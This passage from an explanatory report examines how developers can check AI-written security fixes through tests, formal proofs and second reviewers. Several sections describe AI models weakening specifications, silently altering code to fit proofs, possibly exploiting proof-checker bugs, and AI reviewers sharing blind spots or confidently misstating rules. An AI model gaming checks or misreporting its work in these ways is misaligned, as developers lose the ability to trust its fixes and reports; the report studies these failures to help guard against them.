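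| Replace it with `len > 8` | It rejects safe copies | `off` = 0, `len` = 12 |
| Change the second `>` to `>=` | It rejects a full buffer | `off` = 0, `len` = 16 |
| Replace it with `off + len > 16` | The sum can wrap | `off` = 4,294,967,295, `len` = 2 |
| Keep only `len > 16 - off` | The subtraction can wrap | `off` = 4,294,967,295, `len` = 2 |

The developer can add the missing tests without expert help. The old code copied a full buffer without a sanitizer report, which suggests the program should allow a full-buffer copy. The sanitizer also shows that a copy to the extreme position is unsafe.

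Some mutants are still correct. For example, swapping the two halves of the correct check doesn't change its result, so no test can catch that mutant. Recognising this may take some knowledge of the code.

Mutation testing can also miss a mistake that is already in the fix. If the AI wrote `off + len > 16`, the tool might change 16 to 17 or `>` to `>=`. The developer could write tests that catch every such change and still never try a sum that wraps.

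The method is better at exposing tests that check very little. The squaring test in libsecp256k1 used to run the function and ignore the result, as the contributor theStack (2024) pointed out in *tests*, a proposed change to the library. The function could have returned wrong squares and still passed that test, unless the developers had switched on the library's internal checks. Another contributor had already suggested the algebraic check as a remedy in *fe_sqr tests could be improved* (2023).

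### What can a trillion passing tests prove?

If a fix passes *n* tests on randomly chosen inputs, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than about 3/*n* of all such inputs. This is because a fix that fails on a fraction *p* of inputs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every test, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is larger. After a thousand passing tests the limit is 0.3 per cent, and after a million it is three in a million.

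This limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests. It might be useful for a bug that users run into by accident, if the tests resemble ordinary use. It is of very little use in judging the risk from an attacker, who can look for one bad input and send it every time. If a million random tests of the faulty bounds check all passed, as they probably would, the developer could correctly conclude that the failure rate was below three in a million, but an attacker could still overflow the buffer whenever they wanted.

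The limit also helps little when the failing inputs are extremely rare. OpenSSL's function `BN_sqr`, which squares very large numbers, had such a bug. A computer works on a large number in pieces and carries any excess from one piece to the next, as people do in long addition. `BN_sqr` handled some of these carries wrongly. In its advisory for the bug, CVE-2014-3570, OpenSSL (2015) put the chance of a wrong result for a random input at 1 in 2⁶⁴ on one 32-bit platform and 1 in 2¹²⁸ on the affected 64-bit platforms.

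A trillion is 10¹², and 2⁶⁴ is about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. The chance that a trillion random tests would hit the bug on the 32-bit platform is therefore:

10¹² ÷ (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 1 in 18 million. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 1,750 years to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. On the 64-bit platforms, a trillion tests would have about one chance in 3.4 × 10²⁶.

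The bug went unnoticed for ten years, according to Steinbach and colleagues. The developers of libsecp256k1 found it while testing their own functions against OpenSSL's, though they weren't looking for bugs in OpenSSL. *libsecp256k1 testing* (2015), a post by one of them, explains that they used random numbers with a special form, designed to reach rare cases.

Ralph-Philipp Weinmann later found the same bug again with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular fuzzer. Böck's slides, *Fuzzing Crypto*, show how little code this takes. In outline:

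```c
squared = square(x);
product = multiply(x, x);
assert(squared == product);
```

The code squares a number, multiplies the same number by itself and stops if the results differ. One failing input is almost entirely the byte `E7`, repeated more than two hundred times. Böck noticed that other failing inputs were repetitive too, but he still considers it an open question why fuzzers find such bugs so well. A post in a mailing-list discussion, *Montgomery multiplication bug in OpenSSL?*, describes a similar bug in division. It was discovered because OpenSSL rejected a number that mathematicians had proved prime and that was full of 1s in binary.

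The choice of inputs can matter far more than their number. Steinbach and colleagues recommend random tests that favour zero, values near the upper limit and numbers that force many carries. A developer can try zeros, maximum values and long repeats on almost any code, but may need an expert to suggest less obvious inputs, such as values close to the prime number that a cryptographic method uses.

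Fuzzers also get less guidance from some cryptographic code. The fuzzer AFL keeps an input if it makes the program take a new path, then alters that input to make more. Cryptographers often write code that takes the same path for every input, so that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. When Böck fuzzed OpenSSL's HMAC code, which protects messages against tampering, AFL found only two paths. It usually finds dozens within seconds.

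### Can the AI write the tests as well?

AI tools often write tests along with their fixes. OpenAI's guide *Fix and verify security findings* describes how its Codex Security tool writes a patch and adds regression tests. The tool then reruns the original proof of concept, looks for nearby ways around the fix and checks that legitimate uses still work. These steps are sensible, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often they catch a wrong fix.

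When a model generates both the fix and the tests, the same mistake about the bug can end up in both. If the fix doesn't account for `off + len` wrapping, the tests will probably cover only a few ordinary sums just above and below 16. The faulty check passes them all, so the developer sees more passing tests but gets no new evidence about the mistake.

A model can also write a test that only restates what the code does, by working out what a call returns and recording that as the expected result. Older test generators such as EvoSuite do this openly, assuming the code is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research showing that AI models tend to do it too. In one of the cited experiments, tests detected 25 per cent of faults, but only about 14 per cent when the model had written them from faulty code. Measuring code coverage won't reveal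 the problem, because a test can run every line of the fix and still expect the wrong result.

It might help to base the tests on a description of what the program should do. In the studies covered by *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75 per cent of the prompts that asked a model for an oracle included the program itself, while 30 per cent included a specification. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), Ma gave five models a plain-language requirement, but no code, for each of ten real bugs in a Java library. The models' oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour, although accuracy varied a lot between bugs and models. But Ma wrote the requirements by comparing the faulty code with the official fix, so they already contained the right answer. A developer with a new bug would need to find the right answer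 in a standard or the project's documentation.

Hiding the code from the model can also weaken the tests it writes. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) gave models an input that triggered a known bug and asked them to write the check. The models exposed bugs more reliably when they saw more of the surrounding code, even though it contained the bug. These two experiments don't show how much code to include, but they give no reason to leave out a specification if one exists.

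A developer can require any test for the bug to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, no matter who writes the tests. This excludes tests that check nothing and tests of behaviour that the fix didn't change. The developer only has to run each test twice, which takes no expertise.

Meeting this rule doesn't show that the fix is right, because an overfitted fix meets it easily when the test is the PoC. A wrong test can also meet it. Suppose the AI writes the `>=` fix, which wrongly rejects a full 16-byte copy, and adds a test that expects the rejection. The test fails on the old code, which accepts the copy, passes on the new code, and would fail again if someone corrected the mistake.

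The developer can catch this by looking at why each test failed on the old code. The PoC failed because the sanitizer reported an overflow. The full-buffer test failed only because the old code accepted a harmless copy, so it doesn't demonstrate the reported bug. The full-buffer test changes what the program allows, and the developer should ask for a reason outside the code, such as a rule in the documentation. OpenAI's guide similarly says Codex should ask before guessing the intended security rule.

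Google doesn't yet rely on automatic checks alone. Its OSS-Fuzz service, which fuzzes open-source projects, now sends maintainers fixes written by an AI agent called CodeMender. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service confirms that each fix compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests. Google's engineers then review the fixes, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure while the service is in beta.

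## Can a formal proof stand in for the developer's understanding?

A formal proof can cover every input, and an ordinary program can check each of its steps, so the developer doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. This looks ideal for an AI-written fix in specialised code, since the AI can do the difficult reasoning.

Mathematicians have already used a proof checker in place of full understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about it. According to a talk by Lean (2026), a project that develops a language for writing programs and proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof without fully understanding it.

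A formal proof can replace the developer's understanding of why a fix works, but not of what the fix is supposed to achieve. Scholze knew exactly what his theorem should state, but a developer may not know what a piece of cryptographic code should do, and a proof checker can't determine that. Someone still has to read the specification and the assumptions about the machine, the programming language and the surrounding code.

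### How can a computer cover every input?

A bounded model checker turns a program and a claim about it into a logical formula, then searches for an input that makes the claim false. For the faulty check in the buffer example, `off + len > 16`, it would find two 32-bit numbers whose sum is more than 16 in ordinary arithmetic but at most 16 after wrapping, such as `off` = 4,294,967,295 and `len` = 2. No such pair exists for the correct check, and the checker can prove this by analyzing the bits of the numbers instead of trying all 18 quintillion pairs.

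The bound is usually a limit on how many passes through each loop the checker follows, perhaps ten. It ignores longer runs, and it may also limit the size of arrays. Its result covers every input, but only within those limits. The bounds check has no loop, so the checker can cover it completely.

Deductive verification removes the bound. The programmer writes a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Each loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. In a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list, the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between two markers. Proving that a single pass always preserves the invariant is enough to show that it holds after any number of passes.

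*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides verification tools into two kinds. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. In Lean, which is the second kind, a person or an AI model writes commands that build the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. A Dafny user has to trust the much larger verifier and solver.

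Equivalence checking searches for an input on which two versions of a program differ. It resembles the differential testing described in the previous section, but it covers all inputs instead of a sample. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one.

Alive2 checks the correctness of optimisations in LLVM, a set of compiler components used by many programming languages. An optimisation that replaces `x * 2 / 2` with `x` is wrong for unsigned 32-bit integers. If `x` is 2,147,483,648, doubling it wraps to zero, so the original expression gives zero instead of `x`. For signed integers in C, the replacement is allowed because the language standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens.

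Alive2 takes such rules into account and checks whether the new code does only what the old code was allowed to do. A developer who doesn't know the rules can run it on an AI's fix for a faulty optimisation and, if it finds an error, get a specific input that shows what is wrong. But Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of passes, and it can't determine whether the original program did what its author wanted.

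### The binary search that was proved correct

A program with a sound proof can still have a bug if the proof rests on a false assumption about the computer. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct, tested and published in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. Joshua Bloch later wrote a binary search for Java's standard library with the same bug, which went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

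Binary search repeatedly looks at the middle of the range that is left and discards the half that can't contain the value. Bloch's code calculated the middle position like this:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the value is near the end. In the first pass, `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so `mid` is 749,999,999. The program discards the lower half and sets `low` to 750,000,000. In the second pass, the sum is 2,249,999,999, which exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest number a Java `int` can hold. The sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297, and halving it gives a position of −1,022,483,648. Java stops with an error. In C, the program may read memory outside the array.

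A specification for this line might require the middle position to lie between the two ends. In Dafny, it looks like this:

```dafny
method Midpoint(low: int, high: int) returns (mid: int)
  requires 0 <= low <= high
  ensures low <= mid <= high
{
  mid := (low + high) / 2;
}
```

Dafny can prove that this code meets the specification, because Dafny's `int` has no upper limit and the sum can't wrap. The developer can define a type that has the same range as Java's:

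```dafny
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000
```

If the method uses `int32` instead of `int`, Dafny also requires a proof that every intermediate result fits in the type. It then rejects `low + high`. It accepts `low + (high - low) / 2`, one of the fixes Bloch suggested, because the difference between two non-negative numbers fits, and adding half of it to `low` never gives more than `high`.

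The precondition and postcondition are the same in both versions. Only the model of integers differs, and a developer who doesn't know that integers wrap might see no reason to change it. Likewise, the faulty bounds check `off + len > 16` is correct if integers are unlimited, and an AI could supply a valid proof of it under that assumption.

Some tools make this mistake harder to make. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Verus requires proofs about overflow because it works with Rust's own number types. A developer who had never heard of integer wrapping would learn about it from the error message.

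A bounded model checker could miss the midpoint bug for a different reason, its limit on array size. The failure happens as early as the second pass, but only in an array of more than about a billion elements. A checker that limited arrays to 100 elements could check the whole search on every such array without finding the bug.

Bloch's first fix for C rested on another false assumption. Ozlabs' *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) quotes it:

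```c
mid = ((unsigned) (low + high)) >> 1;
```

The line adds two signed numbers, treats the result as unsigned and halves it. This works if the sum wraps in the usual way, but the C standard doesn't guarantee this. The Ozlabs post, written four days after Bloch's article, complained that he had missed the root of the problem. In February 2008, after a Nokia engineer cited the relevant part of the standard, Bloch changed the fix to convert both numbers to unsigned before adding them. This works because the sum of two non-negative `int` values always fits in an unsigned integer of the same size.

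The assumption in Bentley's proof was harmless at first. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s but common by 2006 at companies such as Google. A proof's assumptions can therefore become false long after someone checks them. Bloch concluded that programmers must test even programs they have proved correct.

### What should a proof about a fix establish?

A developer doesn't need to prove the whole program correct to learn a lot about a fix. Two narrower claims are often enough:

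- The bad state is unreachable. In the buffer example, no pair of `off` and `len` leads to a copy that ends outside the buffer.
- Behaviour is unchanged wherever the old code was right. Every copy that ends inside the buffer still succeeds.

Of the bounds checks discussed earlier, only the correct one satisfies both claims. The check `off + len > 16` fails the first, while the `>=` version and the unconditional error fail the second.

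These claims don't rule out other mistakes. If the function copies the right number of bytes from the wrong source, the fixed version will too, and the proof will still succeed.

The second claim also depends on what "right" means. If the old code counts as right whenever it didn't crash, the correct fix fails the second claim, because it rejects the harmless zero-byte copies that differential testing found beyond the buffer. The C standard gives a reason to accept the change, because it doesn't allow a program even to calculate an address that far past the end of an array. But the developer has to know this rule or find someone who does.

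For memory errors, the language standard settles most questions about what counts as correct behavior. For the PHP function `range`, PHP's developers have to decide which arguments are valid. For a signature scheme, the definition of correct behavior should come from the published standard. If the AI decides what counts as correct while writing the proof, the developer no longer has to trust the fix but still has to trust the AI's specification.

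A developer can check part of the specification by trying to prove the same claims about the unfixed code. The proof should fail, just as a good test should fail before the fix. Dafny accepts the faulty line under the midpoint specification with unlimited integers, so a proof of that specification is no evidence that the bug is fixed.

A failed proof isn't conclusive by itself. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof may fail because the specification is wrong or because the tool couldn't find the argument. An input that breaks the old code is better evidence. If the AI's report was right, the proof of concept should be such an input.

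### Can AI models write the proofs?

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal proof was the expert labour it required. AI models have begun to reduce that labour. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proof. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between attempts.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
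| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of the nine | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Large-number arithmetic, solved by at least one | 48% | 5% | 13% |

The middle row is widely quoted, but it overstates what a developer would get from one model. The bottom row covers only 62 tasks, with ten attempts each, but it is more relevant to cryptography, which depends on this kind of arithmetic. Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

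Models do better when the code already exists and they only have to prove it correct. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1. This task is closer to the developer's situation, since the developer already has a fix.

Newer models can handle harder proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write proofs in Coq, an older tool similar to Lean. With no help from a Coq expert, the model proved every statement they gave it, including all 318 in a library called reglang, where earlier AI provers proved barely one in eight.

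*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) summarises two projects that used Verus. In one, the best combination of model and agent completed over 80 per cent of 849 proof tasks from real verified software. In the other, an AI system called VeriStruct verified 128 of 129 functions in 11 modules. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Claude Code helped verify more than thirty published algorithms, including one for a difficult problem about networks, in a process that included human review.

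Success on individual proofs doesn't yet extend to whole projects. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects in Lean. The strongest agents satisfied over 80 per cent of individual specifications, but they failed to find the invariants shared by different parts of a project and keep everything consistent. A fix usually changes much less code than a whole project contains, so the success rates on individual proofs may be a better guide. But when a fix's safety depends on distant code, as with the added `free(packet)` line discussed in an earlier section, proving it safe requires the kind of shared invariant that the agents failed to find.

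*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that comes very close to automatic repair with proof. It uses Dafny to find suspicious lines, asks a model to replace each one, and runs the verifier on the result. The method assumes that the program has only one bug and that the specification is correct, but a developer with a new bug in ordinary software often has no formal specification.

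### What if the AI proves the wrong thing?

An AI model that also writes the specification can make the proof easy by requiring very little. The postcondition `ensures true` is the extreme case, because any program satisfies it. *Path2Spec* (2026) found that a large fraction of the verified specifications from an existing tool had this postcondition or none. The tool used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so this is poor evidence about current models.

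Newer models make subtler mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for Dafny programs. In different attempts at one program, it produced a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strict and one that was correct. The code passed verification each time. The researchers found the mistakes only when they added tests with known answers and had Dafny check whether each answer followed from the postcondition.

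The midpoint specification is also too weak. It requires only that `mid` lie between `low` and `high`, so a program that always chose `low` would satisfy it. The search would still find the right answer, but on 1.5 billion elements it might take 1.5 billion steps instead of 31. A developer could expose this weakness by having Dafny check that the midpoint of 4 and 6 must be 5. The check would fail because the postcondition also allows 4 and 6.

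People miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an automated check showed that it was incomplete. The corrected version uses an "if and only if" condition. If the condition went in only one direction, such as "everything in the result appears in both lists", a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

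A specification can also repeat a mistake in the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) uses the term "misled" for specifications that verify because the model followed the implementation instead of the requirement. As with the AI-written test for the `>=` check, a successful proof then gives the developer one more reason to trust the faulty code.

Models can also change the code to suit the proof. *Spec-Harness* (2026) criticises existing methods for not checking whether a model has silently altered the program it was supposed to specify. Bursuc and colleagues stopped their models from editing the specifications, and rejected proofs that used commands such as `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without a proof. Even so, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications in a sample of successful results were too weak, and another 15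 per cent were poor translations of the originals.

A developer can catch some of these problems without following the proof. They can compare the code in the proof with the code in the proposed change, line by line. They can also break the fix on purpose, for example by making it always return an error, and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the behaviour the developer removed. This applies the idea of mutation testing to a specification instead of tests.

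### Where do bugs survive in verified software?

The best evidence on the value of proofs comes from people who searched for bugs in formally verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They spent more than eight months searching the verified protocols for mistakes and found none, although such mistakes are common in similar unverified software.

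They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and other resources. One server crashed when only part of a request arrived, because its code treated a single network read as a complete request. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

The remaining two were in specifications. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, though it could carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap and that their definition of correctness didn't require each request to be carried out only once. In another system, a check meant to detect missing photos repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the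 check could never fail.

AI has since made such searches much easier. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude was asked to attack lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. Claude was given the code without its proofs and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on code it believed to be perfect. Over about 19 hours, it ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

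Claude found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To reserve space for *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 to *n*. When *n* is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. This is the same mistake as in the faulty bounds check, and the proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime didn't contain it. Claude also found that a small malicious file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which the AI agents had never verified.

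One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't establish complete correctness, because a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The library's other theorems rule out that case, and a developer would have to read them all to know what the proofs cover.

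Cryptographic libraries show the same pattern, with more serious consequences. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries that rely partly on formal proofs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that reused a nonce after an integer overflow. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication. Cryspen, which develops libcrux, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its guarantees cover only the verified modules and that the rest needs careful review and testing.

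Even in the verified part of a library, the code that is proved correct may differ from the code that runs. The developers of libcrux write their code in Rust and use a tool called hax to translate it into another language, F*, where they prove it correct. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) identifies three kinds of gap between the Rust code and its translation, so a fix could be correct in F* but wrong in Rust.

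If verified code had a bug, then the specification, an assumption or a tool failed to cover it. Proving the fixed code against the same specification would add no evidence about that bug, so the developer first has to correct whichever of these failed.

### Can a false proof fool the checker?

In the summer of 2026, researchers using AI found several ways to make Lean accept false statements. Patrick Hulin discovered one such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs was safe.

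The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. According to a postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he had produced it with AI assistance and it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. This bug also got past the recommended method. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share it, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Lean released a fix on 28 July.

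In August, Lean's developers fixed more kernel bugs, some of which OpenAI's internal models had helped find. Lean's release notes describe one false proof that nanoda, a second checker, also accepted. Using two checkers makes an error less likely to get through, but both can make the same mistake.

A proof can also mislead when the kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The false proof worked only because it assumed the compiler was correct. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists everything a proof assumes, including that the compiler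 is correct.

Someone proving a bounds check in good faith is unlikely to trigger a bug in the proof checker. The risk is greater when an AI agent keeps trying until the checker accepts its work, because the agent may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a real proof. The precautions take no mathematical skill. The developer can update the checker, list the proof's assumptions and ask about any that are unfamiliar, then run a second checker written by other people. The Lean project now publishes a comparison of more than a dozen checkers.

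### Which fixes are worth proving?

Fixes are easiest to prove correct when they are confined to a small piece of code and have an obvious specification, as with a bounds check, a calculation or a compiler optimisation. A bounded model checker or an equivalence checker may be able to determine whether these are correct with little extra work. The developer still has to express the claim in the tool's language and choose a realistic model of integers and memory.

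The work needed for a proof grows quickly when it depends on invariants from the rest of the program. *KVerus* (2026) reports that an AI system verified 23 functions in an operating system's memory manager with 1,387 lines of proof code, or about 60 lines per function, even though the project already had many proofs to build on. Across complete repositories, the system succeeded on 51 per cent of tasks.

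Projects that already have proofs can use even small models. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model small enough to run on local hardware proved 341 of 660 theorems about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. But people had already worked out the theorems, and doing that is much of the difficult work in a new project. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert similarly found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed him as a "project manager" to guide the whole proof.

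Proofs also need maintenance. According to Lean's talk, minor edits to the code could break whole-program proofs made with Z3, an earlier automatic solver. A project that proves a fix correct may have to repair the proof every time someone changes the function, or abandon it.

Large existing programs such as browsers and the Linux kernel still cannot practically be proved correct as a whole, because nobody has a full specification of them. Concurrent code is especially hard to verify, since a proof has to cover every order in which the tasks might run. Most proofs also don't cover how long a program takes or how much memory it uses. In one of the crashes that Fonseca and colleagues found, verified code ran out of memory for its function calls.

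Some proofs about a fix are easy but help very little. For the ECCSI flaw in wolfSSL, a developer could prove that the patched function rejects every signature containing the two dangerous zeros, but that wouldn't show that nobody can forge a signature. To prove that, someone would have to define forgery precisely, describe what an attacker can do and state which mathematical problems the attacker can't solve. Writing that specification takes a cryptographer, even if an AI can write the proof.

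## What does a second reviewer add, human or machine?

A developer who can't judge a fix alone can ask a specialist, a colleague or another AI model to check it. A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one missed, so the benefit depends on how often they miss the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong fixes. If they err independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. If they always miss the same fixes, they both miss 30 per cent and the second review adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, and one formula covers every case:

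P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The second term is the covariance. If both miss rates are 0.3 and the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so 19.5 per cent of wrong fixes get past both reviewers, compared with 9 per cent if their misses were independent.

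Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same wrong fixes, because some are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong fixes are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of those. The other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 50 per cent. Each reviewer then misses 30 per cent overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both reviewers miss the same 1 per cent of the easy fixes and 25 per cent of the hard ones. That averages 13 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their misses were independent overall.

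A second reviewer also rejects some correct fixes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of correct fixes, a developer who merges only what both approve will turn away 19 per cent of them.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that the versions' errors would be independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the individual versions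 were extremely reliable, but two or more failed together on substantially more inputs than expected if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. 23 models each tried to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

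Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 is big enough. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve the code.

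Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but shared mistakes remained. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs.

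*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent errors would have produced. When the same model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on extreme inputs such as maximum values, where a fix like the faulty bounds check also goes wrong.

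AI agents also tend to fail on the same bugs. On 67 of the 213 bugs in PatchBench, all 11 agents failed. Given their average success rate, they would all have failed on fewer than one if their failures had been independent. Several of the agents used the same models, but a gap this large suggests that some bugs were hard for all of them.

### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

A model may approve a mistake in somebody else's work that it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. The researchers then used some of the models to mark the others' answers. These markers gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because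 they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Both papers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A more capable model may therefore catch more errors as a reviewer without being any more independent. But these experiments used older models and general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about code review.

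Two small studies from 2026 are closer to the developer's situation, because they tested AI reviewers on errors planted in code and other technical material. In one of them, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They missed 65 of the same errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

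| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 |
| One by each | 85 of 150 |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Claude, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the models were different. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Song also used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check its accuracy by hand.

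A different model also produces its own false alarms. Song's rough count of 1,995 false alarms from the outside models included 136 claims that some feature or tool did not exist, possibly because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. A developer can check such claims against the current documentation.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested AI review of code that depends on specialist rules. Four AI tools each reviewed five short functions five times, and each function had one planted bug. One function calculated how much spare fuel an aircraft must carry. The rule was 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the bug swapped the two. Gemini caught the bug in all five reviews, but the other three tools never did. All five of Claude's reviews stated that the swapped numbers were the official rule.

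In all 20 reviews, the four tools missed a bug in a function that checked medical diagnosis codes. The function broke a rule in published guidelines, but nothing in the code indicated that the rule existed. Zietsman argues that a reviewer without a specification can only compare code with itself, and that using a different model doesn't solve this. He chose these bugs to test his argument, so the results can't show how often AI reviewers miss such rules in real projects. They do show that unanimous approval from several models can be useless when none of them has the rule.

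### Telling the reviewer to break the fix

A developer can make an AI review more useful by controlling what the reviewer sees and what it has to produce. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from May 2026, recommends checking each reported bug with a separate agent that has no access to the first agent's files or conversation. The second agent receives the code and the proof of concept, but not the first agent's reasoning, because it might simply agree with that reasoning. A change's description can sway an AI reviewer in the same way.

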